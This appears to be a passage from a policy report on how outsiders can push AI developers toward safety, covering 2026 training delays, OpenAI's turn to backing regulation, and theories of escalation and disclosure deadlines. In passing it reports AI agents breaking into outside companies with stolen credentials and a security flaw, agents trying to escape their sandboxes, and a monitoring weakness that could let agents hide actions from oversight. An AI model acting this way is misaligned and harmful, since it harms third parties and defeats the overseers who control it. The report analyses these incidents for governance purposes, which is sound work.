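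The midterm elections may also have affected the timing. The Business Times says the Democrats' victories made safety legislation more likely, and a company that had just slowed down could more credibly ask Congress to slow everyone. But Anthropic had wanted regulation long before the election, so the results explain the timing of its action better than the reasons for it.

Commercial interest is harder to judge. Anthropic had listed on the stock market only 11 days earlier, and a delay might have frightened its new shareholders. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, but they were recovering from a fall the previous week, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

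Anthropic has also delayed a model without any known public campaign. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, might help someone make biological weapons. He postponed the launch for more testing, even though competitors were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts this from a Bloomberg report. The six-week delay in 2026 was much longer, but the 2025 episode makes it more plausible that Anthropic would have delayed somewhat even without outside pressure, because of its own staff and principles.

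Whatever caused it, the delay is small compared with the speed-up METR found. A company that worked twice as fast as last year but stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times last year's progress (2 × 46/52). Anthropic postponed only one model's pretraining rather than stopping all its work.

### How OpenAI came to support regulation

In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing any AI law that might drive start-ups out of the state. *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (Kim, 2026) adds that Greg Brockman made a large donation to Leading the Future, a political committee that wanted uniform federal rules instead of different state laws.

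A year later OpenAI was asking California to make SB 53 stricter. OpenAI had already changed much of its position before the Hugging Face attack, although NDTV called its September appeal for binding federal rules a reversal. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices met SB 53 and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). A company that must follow one state's law has a reason to want other states to copy it, because that is easier than following several different laws.

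On 3 June 2026, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which sets out a plan for federal rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the plan exceeded expectations. In the plan's full text, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI said the world needed "more than voluntary commitments". Lehane used almost the same words in September, when the press treated them as news.

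OpenAI's attitude to the states changed more after the attack. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure, Lehane praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois but warned against "policy creep" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He also said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

Five weeks later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That conduct closely resembles the Hugging Face attack, which almost certainly shaped the request. The attack had triggered none of the state's disclosure rules, according to Constantin (2026)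 in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) encouraged states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted. He endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI had lobbied against some of these bills, but Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but did not mention that the company had opposed the bill before it passed.

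By the time OpenAI endorsed the four bills, all of them had passed the legislature, so it gave up little more than the chance to ask Newsom for a veto. The federal rules it wanted would also apply to its closest competitors. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to reassure investors after a scandal.

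Most likely, OpenAI was already moving towards support for regulation, and the attack and the public reaction made it move faster and accept a larger role for the states. The midterm results can't explain the change because OpenAI made it two months before the vote, though it may have expected Democrats to do well.

### Developers that changed less

Incidents and pressure may not always make developers more cautious. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test in May 2026. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, and does not appear to have announced a training pause comparable to OpenAI's.

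The two cases differ in other ways, though. According to KTVU, Gemini guessed passwords in one break-in and found login details in a public repository in the other two. OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Google's incident was therefore milder, but Google also faced much less legal pressure over it, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

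The newspaper's inquiry is one of the clearer cases of an outsider changing a developer's conduct, since Google had said nothing publicly for about four months. But the inquiry changed only what the public knew, and is not evidence that Google now runs its tests more safely.

More pressure does not always seem to make developers more cautious. Most of the known legal action in 2026 targeted OpenAI, but Anthropic announced the longest single delay. Anthropic's earlier commitments, its staff and its wish to lead on safety probably explain some of that difference.

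### Which changes can outsiders check?

| Change | What outsiders can confirm | What rests on the company's word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's training pauses | That it announced them, and some results of its security work | When training stopped and how much continued |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | That OpenAI did not release it as planned | Why, and whether staff still use it |
| Anthropic's delay | Almost nothing so far | The original schedule and the new one |
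| OpenAI's support for regulation | Its published endorsements | Its motives and what it tells lawmakers privately |

Some independent evidence gives good reason to believe that OpenAI used at least part of its September pause to test its defences, though it does not show that the defences now work. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

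Researchers from METR and Redwood had been inside OpenAI but could confirm only part of its account. During the summer, they found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI has also promised to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI wants to base capability limits on it. The figures could give outsiders a rough idea of how quickly OpenAI is advancing and whether it slows down. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't verify them, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

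Outsiders can sometimes detect bad behaviour without being able to tell whose model is responsible. On 28 September, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce saw tactics similar to those of OpenAI's agents over the same period, but could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. If the agents were OpenAI's, they were still attacking outsiders while the company said that training of its most capable models had stopped; otherwise, the attempts are not evidence of whether OpenAI kept to its pause.

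## How should someone choose between a private approach and escalation?

An outsider with a safety concern must choose a tactic without knowing how often each one works on AI developers. Economists, scholars of regulation and computer security researchers have considered a similar choice, and their answers fit some AI disputes better than others.

### Hirschman on leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a company, organisation or country disappoints them. They can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Someone who cancels ChatGPT uses exit, and a hospital that asks OpenAI for an audit uses voice, which can be private or public.

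A complaint carries more weight when the person complaining could leave, but people who can leave easily have less reason to complain. Hirschman started with the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though its customers could send goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service switched, so the railway lost its strongest critics, and public money covered its losses. A boycott of an AI company could have the same effect if the users who worry most about safety leave and investors make up the lost revenue. A large customer may do better by staying for now and saying what would make it leave.

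Voice usually takes more time and effort than exit, and sometimes more money. In a later article with the same main title, Hirschman added that this burden can become a benefit, since some people value taking part. That helps explain why people join campaigns that their own signature will hardly affect. It also means a campaign can continue because its members find it rewarding, whether or not the company is listening.

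Hirschman also saw a danger in staying too long. Officials in President Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War became its accepted dissenters. Their colleagues knew what they would say, heard them out and carried on. By staying, the dissenters had given up their strongest weapon, resigning in protest. Safety researchers inside a lab could end up in the same position, and so could outside evaluators who never refuse to renew an agreement.

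Leaving doesn't help people who have no relationship with the developer to end. Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription, and nobody can opt out of a danger that affects everyone. These people have to raise their concerns or rely on someone who can impose a penalty.

### The pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that regulators should start with persuasion and get tougher only when a company will not cooperate. They picture the options as a pyramid, with persuasion, which regulators use most, at the base. The pyramid then rises through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and temporary suspension of a licence to permanent loss of the licence at the top.

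Persuasion is cheaper than going to court, so a regulator can deal with more companies. It also preserves the goodwill of managers who already want to comply and would resent being treated as cheats. And it suits industries like AI, where technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite detailed rules.

Friendly inspectors also learn more. When Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, staff often took an inspector aside to point out a problem their managers had refused to fix. They told much less to inspectors who behaved like police. Friendly inspectors could then use what they had learned to take a tougher approach.

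But persuasion needs a credible penalty behind it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20% of companies would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5%.

In an example by the political scientist John Scholz, a regulator wants to remove sulphur from the air, and a company wants to spend as little as possible.

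| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company cooperates** | 100 tons removed, at a cost of $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Company evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, though both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

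If a regulator and a company deal with each other repeatedly, the regulator can use tit for tat, which means being flexible until the company cheats, strict after that, and flexible again once the company complies. A company that starts evading saves $1 million in the first round but pays $1 million more in every later round than it would have by cooperating. Ignoring interest, cooperation is cheaper if the chance of another round after each one is above 50%. OpenAI can expect to deal with California's attorney general for years, but it may never hear again from the organisers of a single petition.

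A regulator also needs penalties of varying severity. If its only power is to close a television station, it can hardly ever use that power, and the station knows it. The European Commission has a nearly full range of measures for AI, from information requests through fines to withdrawing a model from the market. SB 53 gives California little beyond a fine that a large developer would barely notice. Florida skipped most milder measures and asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development.

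Ayres and Braithwaite would raise the penalty the longer a company stalls. Canada did not do this when it sought information from OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The pyramid is hardest to apply when the first failure could be a disaster. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, point out that a regulator facing a catastrophic risk may have to start near the top of it. For example, if a developer is about to run a dangerous test on a poorly isolated system, the regulator should not start with a letter that allows a month to reply.

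Most outsiders also can't impose penalties themselves, but they can turn to someone who can, which John Braithwaite calls "networked escalation". A watchdog group, for example, can take its evidence to an attorney general. Braithwaite's *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* also sets limits on his theory of responsive regulation. It cites research finding that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle, so a harsher last resort doesn't always make the milder steps work better.

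### Private reports with a publication date

In a practice called coordinated disclosure, security researchers report a software flaw to the company confidentially and say when they will publish it. This makes a private request hard to ignore, because the company knows from the start what will happen if it does nothing.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company misses that deadline, the team publishes the technical details at once (Willis, 2021). If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update. It may also allow an extra 14 days when a fix is nearly ready (Google Project Zero, 2019). When attackers are already using a flaw, the company gets only seven days, and Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows at most three more.

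Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* reports that, by the team's own count, companies had fixed 97.7% of the flaws within the deadline by the start of 2020. The deadline isn't the only reason, because software companies usually want to fix security flaws anyway. But it spares the researcher the awkward decision, after months of friendly meetings, of whether to publish the flaw. The same deadline applies to every company, so each has less reason to take publication as a personal attack.

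Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. Under this trial, the team names the company, the product and the deadline but gives no details that would help an attacker (Willis, 2025). It wants to alert other businesses that build on the product, because they will have to pass the fix on to their own users. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings about the change. One drawback is that people may worry about a flaw without knowing how serious it is. The practice has continued, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page for November 2026 lists flaws in Apple's software with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

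An AI evaluator could announce that it has sent a developer a serious finding and will publish it on a certain date. This would work well for a jailbreak that the developer can block, or for a missing system card. The deadline for a complaint about a missing system card could be a week, because publishing it helps no attacker.

A disclosure deadline works badly when no patch exists. If a developer doesn't know how to stop its models from attacking third parties, 90 days may not be enough to find out. Publishing a method for getting help with a biological weapon would be dangerous on any date if the developer couldn't block it. Publishing a method that works on an open-weight model has the same problem, because the developer cannot update copies people have already downloaded. In these cases the outsider can ask the developer for an immediate step, such as stopping a test or restricting access,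 and disclose that the problem exists without publishing the method.

An evaluator also has to be free to publish. Security researchers can often find flaws in their own copy of a program, but someone who studies a developer's internal systems has usually signed a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators should negotiate a publication date before the work starts, while the developer still wants them to come.

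AI may be making a 90-day deadline too long even for ordinary software. Security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks the assumptions behind the deadline no longer hold, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. One assumption is that nobody else has found the flaw. If an AI model can find it next week, a long private warning mostly gives attackers more time.

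### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a full fix is worth 100. A private request has a 30% chance of success, and if it succeeds, the fix comes early enough to be worth the full 100. Going public has a 50% chance of success but reduces access to the developer, a loss of 15. Waiting for a private answer reduces the value of a later fix by 20.

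| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask privately and accept a refusal | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Go public at once | 0.5 × 100 − 15 | 35 |
| Ask privately, then go public after a refusal | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (0.5 × 80 − 15) | 47.5 |

Asking privately first is best here, but only for someone prepared to go public if refused. Someone who would accept a refusal does worse than someone who goes public immediately.

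The order changes if waiting does enough harm. If the delay does harm *d*, asking first is worth 54.5 − 0.35*d*, which falls below 35 once *d* exceeds about 56.

The choice also depends on how likely the developer is to agree in private. With the original penalty of 20 for delay, asking privately first is better if that chance is above about 13%. One large investor's private environmental and social requests to companies succeeded about 13% of the time, and at that rate the two plans would be about equally good.

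A private request may give the developer time to prepare its defence. If that cut the chance that public pressure would succeed from 50% to below about 28%, going public at once would be better.

### What should change the decision?

Urgency matters most when the harm is tied to a specific date. If a developer plans to release a model on Friday, an answer on Monday comes too late, so an outsider who raises a concern privately should ask for a reply by Wednesday. A request for an annual report on safety spending is less urgent and can be discussed over several meetings.

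A private promise is worth less when nobody can check whether the developer kept it. Suppose the developer in the example keeps all of its public promises but only half of its private ones, and the outsider can't tell which. Asking privately first is then worth 32.5, slightly less than going public at once. An outsider who wants to stay private can improve the odds by asking for something visible, such as a published document or access for an independent tester.

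Some requests are beyond what one developer can grant. A company can fix its own filters, but it can't slow down the whole industry. An outsider who wants a general slowdown can still privately ask a company to support a law or let outsiders check its training, but the main request has to go to legislators, who can bind every developer.

The harm from escalating does not always fall on the person who asked. In the example, going public after a refusal is worthwhile only if the resulting loss is less than 40. A watchdog group might lose some meetings, but an employee could lose a job, shares and a career. The employee may do best to ask internally and pass the concern to someone with legal protection or less to lose. Leaking anonymously after an internal complaint is still risky, because managers will remember who raised the subject.

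Retaliation can also reach people outside the company. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* quotes Steven Adler, who wrote that several think-tank sources had told him Nvidia might contact their bosses if it disliked their work. An organisation can reduce this risk by putting its own name on a complaint instead of a junior researcher's.

Starting with steps that can be undone is usually sensible. A campaigner can send a letter privately first and publish it later, since publication can't be undone. A group can call off a boycott, and a plaintiff can settle a lawsuit, though neither will fully restore the old relationship. Nobody can take back a leaked model design. An outsider who is unsure of the facts has a particularly good reason to start in private, because the developer might show that the concern is mistaken.

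Which party an outsider should bring in first depends on what the outsider lacks. If the outsider has suspicions but no proof, an independent evaluator or a journalist may find some. If the proof is inside the company, an attorney general can demand it. If the facts are clear and the developer doesn't want to pay for a fix, a large customer may have more influence. Regulators can keep a report confidential, so approaching one first leaves more options open than approaching the press. A regulator can also ignore the report, so the outsider should decide in advance how long to wait.

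An outside party should first warn anyone in immediate danger. If it discovers that a developer's agents are inside a hospital's computers, it should warn the hospital and the developer on the same day, even if that damages its relationship with the developer.

| Problem | First step | When to escalate | Whom to bring in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A jailbreak that the developer can block | A private report with a publication date | The date passes without a fix | Government testers, then the public |
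| A missing system card | A private request with a short deadline | The deadline passes | The press, and the attorney general if a law requires the card |
| A test that is attacking a third party | A warning to the victim and the developer | The attack does not stop at once | The police or a regulator |
| An industry moving too fast | A public proposal | From the start | Legislators |

### Should outsiders protect their access to labs?

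Many people who work on AI safety want to stay on good terms with the developers, who decide which outsiders may study their unreleased models. Independent investigators read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and government testers examined prototype safeguards, only by invitation. Braithwaite's nursing home inspectors also learned more by being friendly.

Sceptics would treat OpenAI and Anthropic as ordinary profit-seeking firms. Training the best models takes huge sums, they argue, and the investors and technology giants who can provide the money expect a return. A company that refused to release a profitable model for safety reasons would lose its funding to a less careful rival, so a lab's unusual board structure and safety framework will last only until they become too expensive. On this view, a lab's policy staff are lobbyists, however sincere they are, and legislators who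 start from a company's own framework let the company write the first draft of the law. The sceptics make an exception for technical safety research, because a more reliable model is also a better product.

Both groups can find support in developers' conduct. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI opposed SB 53 before praising it. But Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, which is hard to explain by short-term profit, though it may have placed a high value on its reputation among staff and customers.

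Outsiders can choose a tactic without settling what motivates the companies. Scholz models a company that cares only about money, while Braithwaite's fieldwork found managers who also cared about doing right. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit for tat in both cases. Outsiders can talk to a profit-seeking company as long as someone can punish it for breaking its word.

It is more useful to argue about what people give up in return for access. The conditions that build trust between a regulator and a company, such as repeated meetings with the same few people, also make it easier for the company to win the regulator over. Agencies often respond by rotating their inspectors, but that destroys the trust too. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead bring in a public interest group that sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in the negotiations and can sue if the regulator does nothing. SB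 53 gives watchdog groups none of these rights. Until a law does, some people can at least work with a lab privately while others criticise it in public, so that the lab can't silence everyone by giving a few people access.

A related dispute is whether safety advocates should make deals with the industry. In 2025 AI companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The writers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball argued that advocates should accept this in return for federal rules on the most advanced models, even if it meant abandoning allies who cared about other harms from AI. Leicht expected child safety and jobs to crowd out concerns about advanced AI, and the industry's new political committees to weaken the advocates further.

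Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer that the committees' power was exaggerated and that the deal would not pass. Supporters of overriding state laws had failed to get even 50 Senate votes and would probably need 60 next time. He added that betraying allies would make it harder to find new ones. He preferred a narrow exchange in which federal rules on advanced AI would replace only the state rules on that subject.

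So far, Hashim has been closer to right about the advocates' bargaining position, which the break-ins of 2026 and that November's elections both strengthened. But hardly anyone could have counted on those events in 2025, and Congress has not passed the federal rules that Leicht and Ball hoped to get early.
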